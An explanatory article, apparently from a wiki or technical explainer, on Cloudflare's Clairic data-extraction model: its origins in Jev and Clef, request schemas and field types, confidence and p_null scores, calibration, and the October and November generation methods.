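# Clairic, Cloudflare's data extraction model

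## What Clairic does and where it came from

Clairic is an AI model that finds particular facts in text and images and returns them as data that a program can use directly. Cloudflare, a company that runs a worldwide network for delivering and protecting websites, put a preview online on 19 October 2026 and released a redesigned version, free to download, on 18 November. Nearly all the published figures on how well Clairic works come from Cloudflare itself.

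An invoice arrives as an email or a photograph of a sheet of paper, and an accounting program needs the order number, the total and the due date. A person can find these in seconds, but it is hard to write ordinary code that does so because every supplier lays out its invoices differently, and one prints "Amount payable" where another prints "Balance". Each item the developer wants is called a field. The program needs each answer as a typed value, which means it has a fixed data type, such as a number for the total or a date for the due date. The list of fields and their types is the schema. *ai_extract function*, the manual page for Databricks' extraction service, has a short example with just a vendor name, an invoice number and a total amount. A developer can add a type to each field and, for a field such as currency, a list of the permitted codes.

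### How a language model fills in a schema

Developers routinely give this job to a large language model (LLM), a network that answers by writing text. The software first splits the invoice and the developer's instructions into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then runs them through the whole network once, in what is called a forward pass, to get the probability that each token in the model's vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again to get the next one. This loop is called autoregressive generation. Each token depends on the ones before it, so each pass must wait for the previous one to finish, and a reply of thirty tokens takes thirty passes in a row.

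For the invoice, the developer puts the schema in the instructions and asks for the answer as JSON, a plain-text format of names and values that most programming languages can read. Nothing in the loop guarantees that the output is valid JSON. The reply may open with a polite sentence or lack a closing brace, and then the program receiving it can't read it.

Constrained decoding is the usual remedy. Before each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a reply that fits the schema, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the probabilities that remain. Say the model has just written the name of the "total" field, and the next token is "6" with probability 0.5, "8" with probability 0.3 and a dollar sign with probability 0.2. A JSON number can't begin with a dollar sign, so the software removes that option, and the probabilities of the two digits rise to 0.625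 and 0.375. The reply will fit the schema unless something cuts it short, such as a length limit.

*Cloudflare bets you're overpaying an LLM to read your invoices* (Pogorelec, 2026), published when Clairic came out, lists four problems with LLM extraction: broken JSON, digits miscopied by the model, excerpts with no pointer back to the source, and charges for every field's output tokens. Constrained decoding already prevents the broken JSON, but not the other three problems.

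Constrained decoding doesn't correct a misread digit. In the example above, the odds of "6" over "8" are five to three both before and after the software rules out the dollar sign. If the invoice has an 8 there, the model is still more likely to write a 6, and $649 is as valid a number as $849. Constrained decoding can even hide a missing value. If the schema requires a number and doesn't allow the field to be empty, the model has to write a number whether or not the invoice contains one.

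The missing pointer is a similar problem. A developer can add a field for the sentence that supports the answer, but the model writes that sentence token by token too, so the program has to search the invoice to confirm that the sentence appears there.

LLM providers charge more for output than for input, usually about five times as much, according to Almeida (2026) in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*. For GLM-5.3, an LLM that Cloudflare hosts for its customers, the ratio is a little over three, at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to Cloudflare's *Clef-omni adds audio and video input, Clef-flash is now cheaper*. But a reply with only three fields is short. At those rates, a million invoices of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1,400 to read, and thirty tokens of JSON for each would add only $132. The complaint is much stronger when the model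 writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many current LLMs do. A thousand tokens of reasoning per invoice would add $4,400, and the program would have to wait for all of it.

Pogorelec notes that teams deal with bad replies by adding parsers, schema checks and retries. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* compared six such safeguards and found that voting among several answers and asking the model to correct itself did not recover accuracy. They only held back the doubtful records. This is useful if someone can review those invoices, but that person still has to find the right total.

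### From Jev to Clairic

The line of models that includes Clairic began with Jev, which the start-up TypeSafe AI announced in a post dated 14 September 2026. TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, had earlier worked at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT. He calls Jev a "System One" model, which echoes the psychologists' label for fast, intuitive thinking. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers "decision model", which is clearer because Jev scores a given set of answers and writes no text.

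A developer using Jev sends a "state", which is a piece of text or a record, along with one or more questions about it. Willison describes yes/no, choice and score questions. For a yes/no question, which TypeSafe calls a "noul" (short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution), Jev returns the probability that the answer is yes. For a choice question, it returns a probability for each option the developer has listed. For a score question, it returns a position on a scale whose levels the developer has described. This format of state and questions is the System One interface.

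Because the possible answers are fixed in advance, Jev doesn't have to generate text and can answer all the questions in parallel. Answering many questions should therefore take about as long as answering one. Almeida reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 329 seconds for leading LLMs. Jev cost $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output.

Almeida also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true only in the sense that it can't return an answer outside the list. It can still pick the wrong one, and it gives no explanation when it does. This bothered Willison, who calls the design a step further towards black-box systems. If Jev marks a message as spam, the developer learns the probability but not which words produced it. When Willison had it rate every city in the San Francisco Bay Area on whether it was a "Good city?", Cupertino ranked highest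 and East Palo Alto lowest.

The format also limits Jev to answers that the developer has listed as options, as two of the joke projects that Willison collected show. One used Jev to work out how many spaces to put in front of a piece of text. Its options ran from "0 spaces are needed" to "10 spaces are needed", so Jev could never answer 11. The other turned Jev into a chatbot, a terrible one by Willison's account, by repeatedly asking which symbol should come next. In effect, it rebuilt autoregressive generation out of multiple-choice questions. An invoice total poses the same difficulty, since no developer can list every amount that a supplier might charge.

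Imitations appeared within days. A week after the announcement, Willison pointed to Kev, a set of small models that copied the idea and were built on the freely available Qwen 3.5. Lane (2026) later described "the wave of APIs that followed" in *Consistent But Wrong*. Cloudflare joined on 1 October, presenting two decision models, Clef and the smaller Clef-flash, in *Introducing Clef* (2026). They were the first models trained by the team behind Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running AI models on its own network.

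Clef follows the System One interface, so developers using Jev can switch by changing the web address and the model's name. It accepts up to 64 questions per request and, unlike text-only decision models, up to four images. Cloudflare measured median response times of 209 milliseconds for Clef, 39 for Clef-flash and 524 for Jev, and reported that one of its two models scored best on 7 of 10 benchmarks. But Clef-flash, the smaller model, is not a safe replacement for Jev, because it scored 66.8 to Jev's 89.3 on CLINC150+OOS, which tests how well a model sorts customers' requests by what they want and includes requests that fit no category.

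Clef-omni came next, on 9 October. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef-omni with full multimodality* (2026) describes it as handling audio, video, images and text together. At the same time, Cloudflare cut the price of Clef-flash from $0.090 to $0.038 per million input tokens, just under Jev's price. In exchange, the hosted Clef-flash takes at most 24,000 tokens at a time, down from 64,000.

Unlike these models, Clairic can supply an invoice total that the developer hasn't already listed. *Introducing Clairic, a new System One class of extraction models* (2026), Cloudflare's announcement of 19 October, lists Clairic's tasks as extracting, computing, estimating and forecasting. The developer still sends a state, but with a schema instead of questions. The October preview, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training), ran on Workers AI and produced its answers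 in a single forward pass.

杨 (2026), in *Cloudflare 推出全新抽取模型 Clairic，不生成文本直接输出强类型结构化数据*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, explains that Clef suits cases where the options are known beforehand, while Clairic is for answers that nobody can list in advance. These include the total on an invoice, a delivery date, the number of days a parcel was late or the likely cost of a repair. For a customer complaint, a developer could use Clef to choose which team should handle it and Clairic to find how much the customer paid. The division isn't strict, because the November version of Clairic also accepts yes/no fields and fields with a fixed list of values.

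Cloudflare intends Clairic and Clef to work together. In its example, a customer reports a damaged product. Clairic extracts the facts from the message, Clef chooses between a refund and a repair, and an LLM writes the reply. This kind of pipeline, in which small special-purpose models do the early steps and an LLM does only the writing, is called a cascade. In one test Cloudflare ran on this workflow, the cascade took 69% less time and cost 49% less than a pipeline that used an LLM at every step.

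Clairic's output is free, like Jev's. 杨 gives the preview's price as $0.10 per million input tokens. At that price, the million invoices in the earlier example would cost $100, compared with $1,532 for GLM-5.3 without any reasoning. About nine-tenths of that saving comes from the lower input price and the rest from free output. Some LLMs also have low input prices. Willison lists OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano at $0.05 per million input tokens, half of Clairic's rate. For a short schema, then, a developer should compare Clairic with a small LLM before attributing the savings to the new format.

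Pogorelec reported in October that Cloudflare planned to publish Clairic's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and Cloudflare did so on 18 November. Cloudflare's *An updated Clairic and Clairic-flash are now open-weight* (2026) announced the end of the preview and the release of two models, an updated Clairic with 27 billion parameters and Clairic-flash with 9 billion. Cloudflare had also changed the method, and Clairic now writes ordinary text and number fields token by token, filling in all these fields at once.

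Local Model Watch's *「clairic」情報抽出特化型のマルチモーダルモデル* (2026), a Japanese guide for people who run models on their own machines, describes how Cloudflare built and licensed the new Clairic. Cloudflare started with Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that handles text and images, and added PDF files to the inputs. It released Clairic under the Apache 2.0 licence, which it had already chosen for Clef. Anyone may use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially, as long as they pass on the licence text and note their changes. The guide dates the model's download page to 17 October, which is before the preview, so Cloudflare's own announcement is a better source for the date of the open release.

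Clairic's file is 51.7 gigabytes, and Local Model Watch estimates that running the model takes about 62 gigabytes of graphics memory, which means using an 80-gigabyte data-centre chip. A company with such a chip can now process its invoices without sending them to Cloudflare, and outside researchers can test the model themselves.

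## What a request contains and what the answer guarantees

A request to Clairic contains a state and a schema. For an invoice, the state might be the document's text and the email it came with. The developer can also attach up to four images, for example of a crumpled receipt or a broken product.

The request has to contain everything the answer depends on. If a customer writes that a parcel came "last Tuesday", Clairic can't work out the delivery date unless the state also includes the date of the email. The November release accepts JSON as well as plain text, so a developer can send the customer's message with the matching order record from a database.

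Clairic has no fixed limit on the number of fields, according to 杨, whereas Clef is limited to 64 questions. When a request has more fields than Clairic can handle at once, the service splits them into several jobs that run in parallel.

杨 counts seven field types in the October preview. Pogorelec names four of them: number, date, list and estimate. Text was presumably another, since the preview could return passages from the source. For the November release, Local Model Watch lists thirteen:

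- text, number and boolean (yes or no)
- date, time, date with time, and duration
- enum (one value from a fixed list), list, and object (a group of named values)
- computation, estimate and forecast

That is six more than in October, though some may be old types that Cloudflare split in two. The object type is useful for invoices with several products, because a developer can ask for a list of objects, each with a description, a quantity and a price, so that the program can match each price to its product.

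Before the November release added PDF support, developers had to convert PDFs to text or images. A five-page contract converted at one page per image didn't fit in a request.

Typed fields are useful for running software as well as for paperwork. Steyer (2026), in *Clef, Clairic, and CopilotKit*, uses the two Cloudflare models to operate an application. Clef selects the tool, meaning the function to run, and Clairic extracts that function's parameters from the user's message. A flight search, for instance, might need a destination, a number of passengers and a departure date, and it will fail if the date arrives as "next Friday". Steyer saves time by running the two models in parallel, but Clairic then starts before Clef has chosen a function, so the schema has to cover every function Clef might pick.

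### Four kinds of answer

The simplest answers are values copied from the source, such as the invoice number and issue date in a Cloudflare example that 杨 describes. In the same example, Clairic computes the due date and the total with tax and shipping. If the issue date is 3 November and the supplier allows 30 days for payment, the due date is 3 December, even if that date appears nowhere on the invoice. Anyone with the invoice can check a copied value by finding it there and a computed value by repeating the calculation.

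Estimates and forecasts are harder to check. An estimate is a figure that the source gives some evidence about but doesn't settle, such as the cost of repairing a dented washing machine. Clairic has only the evidence in the request, and a description like "it arrived damaged" provides little. A forecast predicts a future value, such as tomorrow's number of airline passengers, from earlier figures in the state. Measuring the accuracy of these answers requires comparing many of them with the repair bills and passenger counts that follow.

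An accounting program shouldn't treat all four alike. It could reasonably pay a supplier the total printed on an invoice, but not pay a repair shop an amount that Clairic estimated from a photograph.

### What comes back

For each field, Clairic returns either a value of the requested type or null. An invoice with the line "Tax: $0.00" should give 0 in the tax field, and one that never mentions tax should give null. Some programs turn nulls into zeros when they save a record, which erases this difference.

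Fields with a single value also come with a confidence score for the answer and p_null, the model's probability that the input doesn't contain the value. p_null is useful even when Clairic returns a value. For example, if an order number comes back with a p_null of 0.3, the model's output gives a 30% chance that the message contains no order number, and a program could send that message to a person to check.

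Extracted text comes with character offsets, the positions in the source where the text starts and ends. In the sentence "Order 4471 arrived broken.", the order number starts at position 6 and ends just before position 10, counting from zero. The program can cut out those characters and confirm that they match the answer, or highlight them for a person checking the record. The offsets provide the pointer that Pogorelec complained was missing from LLM extraction.

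Offsets don't show that Clairic chose the right passage. If the customer mentions an old order and a new one, the offsets may point to the wrong order number, although a reviewer will see the mistake quickly. Offsets also can't help with a photographed receipt, which has no characters to count, or with a computed total that isn't in the text.

For estimates and forecasts, Clairic returns a median and an 80% interval. The true figure is equally likely to fall above or below the median. Suppose Clairic returns a median repair cost of $240 and an interval from $180 to $330. If the 20% outside the interval is split evenly between the two ends, one repair in ten should cost less than $180 and one in ten more than $330. Testing is needed to show whether real costs fall inside such intervals 80% of the time.

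杨 reports that Clairic also returns 99 quantiles on request, which are the values below which the true figure should fall with a probability of 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. Developers can use them to answer questions that the median and interval can't. A company that wants to set aside enough money to cover 95% of repairs can use the 95th quantile. To find the chance that a repair will cost more than the $300 price of a new machine, the program looks for the quantile nearest to $300. If that is the 84th, the chance is about 16%.

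### Cloudflare's sample email

Cloudflare demonstrated the October preview on a customer's email, and Pogorelec reports the results. The email contained a price of $649.00 and tax of $52.10. Clairic returned the correct total of $701.10, which a tool that only copies passages could not have returned because the email never states it.

Clairic also counted 11 days between the delivery on 3 October and the customer's message on 14 October. The count would be 12 if both dates were included. A shop with a strict returns policy needs to specify in its schema which method to use, since either answer is a valid number.

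In the third result, Cloudflare asked for a tracking number, which the email didn't contain. Clairic returned null with a p_null of 1, but it also included the $52.10 tax as a fallback guess, with a confidence of 0.42.

A program can go wrong here in a single line. In this sketch, "value" is the official answer and "guess" is the fallback:

```
# Wrong: stores 52.10 as the tracking number
tracking_number = answer.guess

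# Right: stores a number only if there is one
if answer.value is null:
    ask the customer for the tracking number
else:
    tracking_number = answer.value
```

The first version causes no error message, because "52.10" is a valid value if the tracking field holds text. A check that the answer appears somewhere in the email would also pass, because the email contains that figure. A rule specific to tracking numbers, such as a minimum length of eight characters, would catch the mistake, but the developer would have to think of that rule in advance, and checking for null is much easier.

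The 0.42 may seem odd next to a p_null of 1. If the email certainly has no tracking number, the chance that any guess is right should be zero. The two numbers fit together if the confidence score assumes that a value exists. The chance that the guess is right is then

(1 − p_null) × confidence = (1 − 1) × 0.42 = 0.

With a p_null of 0.5, the same guess would have a 21% chance. This is an interpretation of the two numbers, but even if it is wrong, a program that accepts everything above a confidence of 0.4 without checking p_null would accept the tax as a tracking number.

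### How far to trust the confidence score

Cloudflare advises developers to use the confidence scores to decide which answers to process automatically and which to send to a person, according to 杨. The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If a person can check an answer for $1 and a wrong answer costs the company $2.50 to fix, skipping the check makes sense when the chance of a mistake is below 40%, because the expected cost of a mistake is then below $1. The program should therefore accept answers with a confidence above 0.6.

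This only works if an answer with a confidence of 0.65 is right about 65% of the time. This property is called calibration, and a model doesn't have it automatically. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, measured it for Jev, which had to sort each message into one of 77 categories. When Jev gave a probability of 1.0, it was right 97.5% of the time. When it gave a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, it was right only 44% of the time. With the costs above, the company would accept the answers in that range expecting mistakes to cost about 88 cents per answer. They would actually cost $1.40 per answer, so checking all of those answers would be cheaper.

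Jev is a different model with a different task, so these figures don't carry over to Clairic, but the repair might. Islam used just 50 messages whose right category was known to fit one number, a "temperature", which cut the calibration error by a third. The method raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 2, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The ranking stays the same, so Jev picks the same categories and makes the same mistakes. But its probabilities more closely match how often it is right, and the program is better at choosing which answers to send to a person.

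A developer using Clairic could try something similar after checking about fifty answers by hand. Doing this separately for each field would be best, because a model can be reliable on totals but overconfident about delivery dates.

### Well formed and correct

Pogorelec quotes Cloudflare on the limits of its guarantee: "The architecture makes every answer well formed, not necessarily correct." A date field will contain a date or null. The date 03/04/2026 on an invoice means 3 April if the supplier is British and 4 March if it is American, but either answer would satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also applies to each field separately, so Clairic could return a price, a tax and a total that are all valid numbers but don't add up.

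An LLM under constrained decoding offers nearly the same guarantee, so valid output alone is a weak reason to switch to Clairic. A better reason is that Clairic always allows null as an answer, while the developer of an LLM pipeline has to remember to permit it. Clairic also supplies p_null and the offsets with each value, without extra work.

Constrained decoding can make an LLM's answers less accurate if the schema doesn't let the model write out its working before the answer. In the sample email, the price begins with a 6, but adding the lower digits carries the total past 700. An LLM writes numbers from left to right, so if the schema has only a field for the total, the model must get the 7 right before it has written out any of the addition. A text field before the total would let it write out the addition first.

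Two papers support this explanation. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, argued that a format which permits only the final answer weakens a model's reasoning. They let models reason freely and constrained only the answer, which improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on tests of symbolic mathematics and logic. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, used a format with a place for reasoning before the answer, and found that constrained decoding raised accuracy on three reasoning tasks by up to about 4 points. The constraint therefore does little harm, and may even help, as long as the model can write down its intermediate steps.

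This matters little for an invoice number, which the model only has to copy, but it does affect the comparison with Clairic on computed fields. A developer can let an LLM write out its working and pay for the extra tokens. Clairic's October preview wrote no text, so it could not do this.

### Where the arithmetic stops being reliable

Cloudflare called the preview an early checkpoint and said which kinds of arithmetic looked reliable. These included calculations of one or two steps, Pogorelec reports, and simple date arithmetic, according to 杨. Long chains of calculations, in which each step needs the previous result, did not look reliable, nor did sums over many table rows. Cloudflare advised leaving these to ordinary code.

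Calculating the total in the sample email takes one step, and subtracting a discount would add a second. A partial refund on a cancelled subscription takes four, because the program has to subtract the discount, divide by twelve, multiply by the months remaining and subtract a cancellation fee.

Small error rates compound over such chains. Suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent. It would complete two steps correctly 96% of the time, but ten steps only 82% of the time. Adding up a table of 40 rows takes 39 additions, so the model would return a valid number every time but the right total less than half the time.

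Developers can avoid this by asking Clairic only for the numbers and doing the arithmetic in code, which doesn't make mistakes in addition. For a long invoice, the developer requests a list of the row amounts and has the program add them up. Clairic can still misread or skip a row, but many invoices print a total, which the developer can request as a separate field and compare with the sum. If the two differ, either Clairic or the supplier has made a mistake, and somebody should look at the invoice before paying it.

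Local Model Watch reports that the November release has new output components, which Cloudflare trained specifically for computed dates and explicit arithmetic. *CloudflareがClairicを一般公開し、軽量版Clairic-flashも出した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Cloudflare's announcement, adds that the new version handles tables, lists and dates more reliably and stays closer to the source material.

Better table reading should give more accurate rows to a program that does the addition itself, but it doesn't show that Clairic can now add up forty rows. Neither account gives a new limit on steps or rows, so a developer should keep to the October advice for long calculations unless tests on their own documents show that the November model can do them.

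## How the model produces its values, before and after the November redesign

The October preview of Clairic produced the values for all its fields in a single forward pass, without writing any text. The November release writes the values of ordinary text and number fields token by token. This takes longer but avoids a weakness of producing every value at once.

### Why one pass is fast

A network can process a whole invoice at once because all the invoice's tokens are available from the start. In each layer of the network, the chip works on all of them in parallel. The network writes its output one token at a time, because each token can't be produced until the one before it exists.

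Writing also makes poor use of the chip, which has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every pass. The model reads a 1,000-token invoice in one pass, so the chip uses each weight a thousand times per fetch, but writing takes a new pass for every token. The software keeps the intermediate results from the invoice, so the invoice doesn't have to be processed again for each new token.

The time for a request is therefore roughly

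time = reading time + (number of output tokens × time per token)

This example applies the formula to assumed numbers: a model with 27 billion parameters in a 52-gigabyte file, and a chip that fetches 2,600 gigabytes and performs 270 trillion operations per second. Fetching the weights takes 20 milliseconds, which is the time needed to write each token. Reading takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so reading 1,000 tokens takes 54 trillion operations, or 200 milliseconds. If an LLM of this size replies with 40 tokens of JSON, the request takes 200 + 40 × 20 = 1,000 milliseconds. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the request takes 21 seconds. A model that needs only the reading pass takes 200 milliseconds.

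InsiderLLM's *Jev Mode on a 3090* reports measurements of a real model of this size, Qwen3.6-27B, on a gaming graphics card. Each written token took about 26 milliseconds. Choosing an answer from a list was 1.3 times as fast as writing one of 4 tokens, and 5.5 times as fast as writing one of 50. In the formula, the 1.3 gives a reading time of about 350 milliseconds and the 5.5 gives about 290. These agree fairly well, since rounding in the 1.3 accounts for most of the gap. The two methods got 21 and 23 of 47 answers right, a difference too small to mean much.

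According to InsiderLLM, most of a short JSON reply from an LLM consists of quotation marks, braces and field names that the schema has already fixed. Not generating them can save a lot of time, even when the values are short.

### Two plausible amounts and one impossible answer

A single pass works well for choosing from a list. According to Cloudflare's developer documentation, Clef-omni scores every allowed answer in one pass, which takes about 20 milliseconds for a text request. If the options are $649.00 and $701.10, the model assigns one probability to each whole amount, so the answer is always one of the two.

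A simple way for the model to produce an amount without a list is to have a separate output for each digit and fill them all in at the same time. Suppose an email contains a price of 649.00 and a total of 701.10, the developer has asked only for the "amount", and the model gives each a probability of one half. If the software picks each digit independently, it can combine the 7 and the .10 from the total with the 49 from the price and return 749.10, which is neither amount.

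This would happen often. Four digits differ, so there are sixteen possible results, and fourteen of them are mixtures. Even if the model gives 649.00 a probability of 0.9, software that draws each digit at random according to its probability will take all four of those digits from 649.00 only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66% of the time. Nearly all the other answers are mixtures.

Always taking the most probable digit is better. With two candidates, it gives the more probable amount every time. With three, it can still go wrong. Say the email also mentions an earlier quote of 729.50, and the probabilities are 0.4 for 649.00 and 0.3 for each of the others:

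| Digit | Probabilities | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7: 0.6, 6: 0.4 | 7 |
| Second | 4: 0.4, 0: 0.3, 2: 0.3 | 4 |
| Third | 9: 0.7, 1: 0.3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 0: 0.4, 1: 0.3, 5: 0.3 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0: 1.0 | 0 |

The result is 749.00, an amount that nobody mentioned.

Autoregressive generation avoids this because each choice changes the probabilities for the next one. Once the model has written a 7, the price of 649.00 is out, and the next digit can only be the 0 of 701.10 or the 2 of 729.50. In symbols, an autoregressive model gives three digits the probability

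P(d₁) × P(d₂ given d₁) × P(d₃ given d₁ and d₂)

whereas independent choices use P(d₁) × P(d₂) × P(d₃) and lose the connections between the digits. The autoregressive model may still pick the wrong amount, but that amount will at least be one of the candidates.

### How researchers have dealt with the problem

The problem is familiar from machine translation. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Gu, Bradbury and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that produces all the words of a translation at once. Its example is "Thank you", which can be "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German. If a model picks the two words independently and allows both translations, it also allows "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön". The paper calls this the multimodality problem, because the probabilities have several peaks, or modes.

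One of their remedies was to train the system on translations by an ordinary autoregressive model instead of by people. People translate the same phrase in many ways, while a model is more consistent, so the system has fewer alternatives to mix up. It still scored at least 2 points lower than the autoregressive model on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones.

*Mask-Predict* (Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues, 2019) used a model that produced all the words of a translation at once, erased those with the lowest probabilities and predicted them again using the remaining words. After a fixed number of rounds, the translations came within about 1 BLEU point of those from an ordinary model. Each round requires another pass through the model, which takes up some of the time saved by producing all the words at once.

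Diffusion language models apply a similar idea to text in general, filling in or revising many tokens at each step. They have the same trouble when a step covers too many tokens. *Fast-dLLM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two-word poker hands, where "high card" and "full house" can combine into "high house". Its method fills in only the tokens whose probability passes a threshold and leaves the rest for later steps.

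The threshold works because choosing each part independently does little harm when every part is nearly certain. If each of five digits has a probability of at least 0.99, the whole number has a probability of at least 0.95, however the digits depend on each other. A single pass is therefore fairly safe for a clearly printed total with no competing amounts, but risky for a long email thread with three different amounts.

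*Next-Concept Modeling* (Kumbong, Khare and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach, in which a model represents a text as several levels of codes, from coarse to fine. The model produces the levels in that order, generating all the codes within a level in parallel. If the method carried over to the email, the model could determine which amount the answer refers to at an early level, then produce the digits together without mixing in digits from another amount.

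Ré (2026), a team member, reports in the paper of the same name that the model ran 21 times as fast as the strongest diffusion model on LM1B, a standard collection of sentences, and produced better text. It also beat both diffusion and autoregressive models at Sudoku, a good test of this problem because every digit limits what the others can be. But the speed comparisons are with diffusion models, so they don't show how much time the method would save over an ordinary LLM.

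Another solution is to guess several tokens in parallel and then check them. The Hugging Face page *Qwen3 8b dflare* describes DFlare, a small network that drafts tokens in blocks of 16 for a larger model, Qwen3-8B. The larger model can check a whole block in one pass because it can read all the drafted tokens at once. If the draft is 749.10 and the larger model would itself produce a 0 after the 7, it keeps the 7 and rejects the rest.

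DFlare was on average 5.46 times as fast as generating one token at a time across six benchmarks, and it gave the same output Qwen3-8B would have produced on its own. Checking tokens takes extra passes, but far fewer than generating them one at a time.

### What is known about the October preview

None of this shows that the preview mixed up digits. Pogorelec and 杨 both report that it produced its answers in a single pass, but neither explains how it arrived at a number such as 701.10, and it may not have built numbers from digits.

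A network can also output a number as a single quantity, which rules out mixed digits but can still produce a value that isn't in the email. If 649.00 and 701.10 are equally likely and the network was trained to minimize average squared error, its best answer is their mean, 675.05. A third method is to pick one whole number from the email, which avoids both problems but can't produce a total that the email doesn't state. The preview did produce such a total, so it must have had some other way to get at least its computed values.

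According to Steyer, a text field returned a continuous span of the input, along with its offsets. An estimate field returned a distribution within a range the developer had declared, and a forecast field returned one such estimate for each future step. For numbers, the developer could ask for whole numbers or set the number of decimal places.

When the model returns a span, it only has to mark where the passage begins and ends, and ordinary code can do the copying. An order number copied this way can't contain a misread digit, although it may be the wrong order number.

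### Parallel slots

In November, Cloudflare moved ordinary text and number fields to what it calls parallel slot autoregressive generation. A slot holds one field's answer. According to Local Model Watch, the model generates each token of a field using the tokens it has already written for that field. The model stops writing a field when it produces that field's end marker, a special token that means the value is complete.

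Take an order number of 4471, a total of 701.10 and a short product code, "KX-2040-B7". If each character is one token, the three fields fill up like this:

| Field | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | 4 | 4 | 7 | 1 | end | | | | | | |
| Total | 7 | 0 | 1 | . | 1 | 0 | end | | | | |
| Product code | K | X | - | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | - | B | 7 | end |

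Each column shows one step. By the second step, the total already begins with 7, so the 4 of 649.00 is no longer likely to come next. This is how slots deal with the independence problem inside a field.

The time now depends on the longest field instead of the whole reply:

time = reading time + (tokens in the longest field × time per token)

With the numbers assumed earlier, this takes 200 + 11 × 20 = 420 milliseconds, compared with 200 for a single pass and 1,000 for an LLM writing JSON. Writing three tokens in one step takes barely longer than writing one, because the chip fetches the weights once for all three. The speed advantage over an LLM therefore grows with the number of fields. Thirty fields of this length would still take about 420 milliseconds, but an LLM that needed 400 tokens to write them as JSON would take 8,200 milliseconds.

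One long field can slow the whole request. If the developer also asks for the customer's description of the damage, and that description is 200 tokens long, the request takes 4.2 seconds, and the order number may not be returned until then. Sending the long field as a separate request would help, since requests can run at the same time. In Steyer's flight assistant, one call to Clef and one to Clairic each took just over 600 milliseconds, and running both at once took 626 milliseconds.

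The new Clairic is also three times the size of the preview, with 27 billion parameters rather than 9 billion. On the assumed chip, a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 67 milliseconds to read the invoice and about 7 milliseconds to write each token. The preview would take 67 milliseconds in total, and the new Clairic would take 420 milliseconds, about six times as long. Slots account for a factor of two and the larger network for a factor of three. Clairic-flash has 9 billion parameters, so it would take about 140 milliseconds if it uses slots in the same way. These figures illustrate the mechanism, and real times also depend on the hardware and how many other requests it is handling.

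#### Fields can still disagree with each other

Slots connect the tokens within a field but, as Local Model Watch describes them, they don't connect one field to another. Suppose a customer's email mentions two orders, number 4471 for $649.00 and number 4520 for $701.10, and the schema has one field for the order number and one for the total. If the model gives each order a probability of one half in both fields and the software picks each value at random, about half the records will pair an order number with the other order's total. Both values appear in the email, so checking each one against it wouldn't reveal the error.

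An LLM generating ordinary JSON can use the order number it has already written when it writes the total. Filling slots in parallel is faster but loses this advantage, so the number and the total may come from different orders. A developer can reduce this risk by being specific in the schema, for example by asking for the number and the total "of the most recent order", so that both slots describe the same order.

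#### The other output layers

Clairic uses a different method for calculations, estimates and forecasts than for ordinary fields. The last part of a network, called the output layer or head, turns the network's internal numbers into an answer. In an LLM, this layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Clairic's new components for computed dates and explicit arithmetic are output heads, and Local Model Watch also mentions predicted values and durations.

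Treating forecasts separately makes sense because a probability distribution is awkward to write as text. Writing the 99 quantiles of one forecast in sequence, at six tokens each, would take almost 600 tokens, or about 12 seconds on the assumed chip. The model would also have to write the numbers in rising order. A dedicated head can produce all 99 together.

The case is less clear for computed totals. An LLM can write out the addition before it gives the answer, but a separate head may not have room to do this. "Explicit arithmetic" could mean that the head selects the numbers and the operation, and ordinary code computes the total. That would be the most reliable design, but the phrase is too vague to confirm it.

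### Why Cloudflare changed the method

Customers suggested many uses for Clairic after the preview came out, according to technews. Some wanted to extract items from images such as receipts, and others wanted to read values in support tickets. Cloudflare cited this feedback as background to its decision to drop the single pass for ordinary text and number fields. It also wanted to clarify Clairic's role as an extraction model.

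Photographed receipts and support tickets are both hard for the older method. If text fields could only return spans of the input text, the preview couldn't directly return a shop's name from a photographed receipt. A model that writes its answer can transcribe the name from the image. Support tickets are hard because a long exchange may mention several orders, dates and amounts, and choosing each value independently causes the most errors there. These difficulties probably explain the change, though Cloudflare may have had other technical reasons.

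The new method also suits the base model, Qwen3.8-27B. Cloudflare's *qwen3.8-27b* page lists general text generation as one of the model's purposes, so Alibaba had already trained it to write text one token at a time. With slots, Clairic can use that ability directly for names and numbers, and only the special heads need training for a different kind of output.

Clairic scores much better than the preview in Cloudflare's tests, but Cloudflare switched to a larger base and changed the method at the same time, which makes it harder to say how much the new method helped. Clairic-flash is a fairer comparison because it is the same size as the preview. It also scores better than the preview, though its training may differ in other ways.

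Writing the answer brings back one of the old problems with LLMs, which is that the model can miscopy a digit in an order number. This can't happen when a model copies a span. For a text document, a program can still check the order number easily by searching for it in the source. For a photograph, the best check may be a rule about the number's format, or review by a person.

Ensuring valid types also takes more care than before, because a model that writes token by token could put an answer like "about 700" in a number slot. Constrained decoding would prevent this. Local Model Watch reports that the answers still follow the types in the schema, so the November release must use constrained decoding or something equivalent.

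### A new model at the old address

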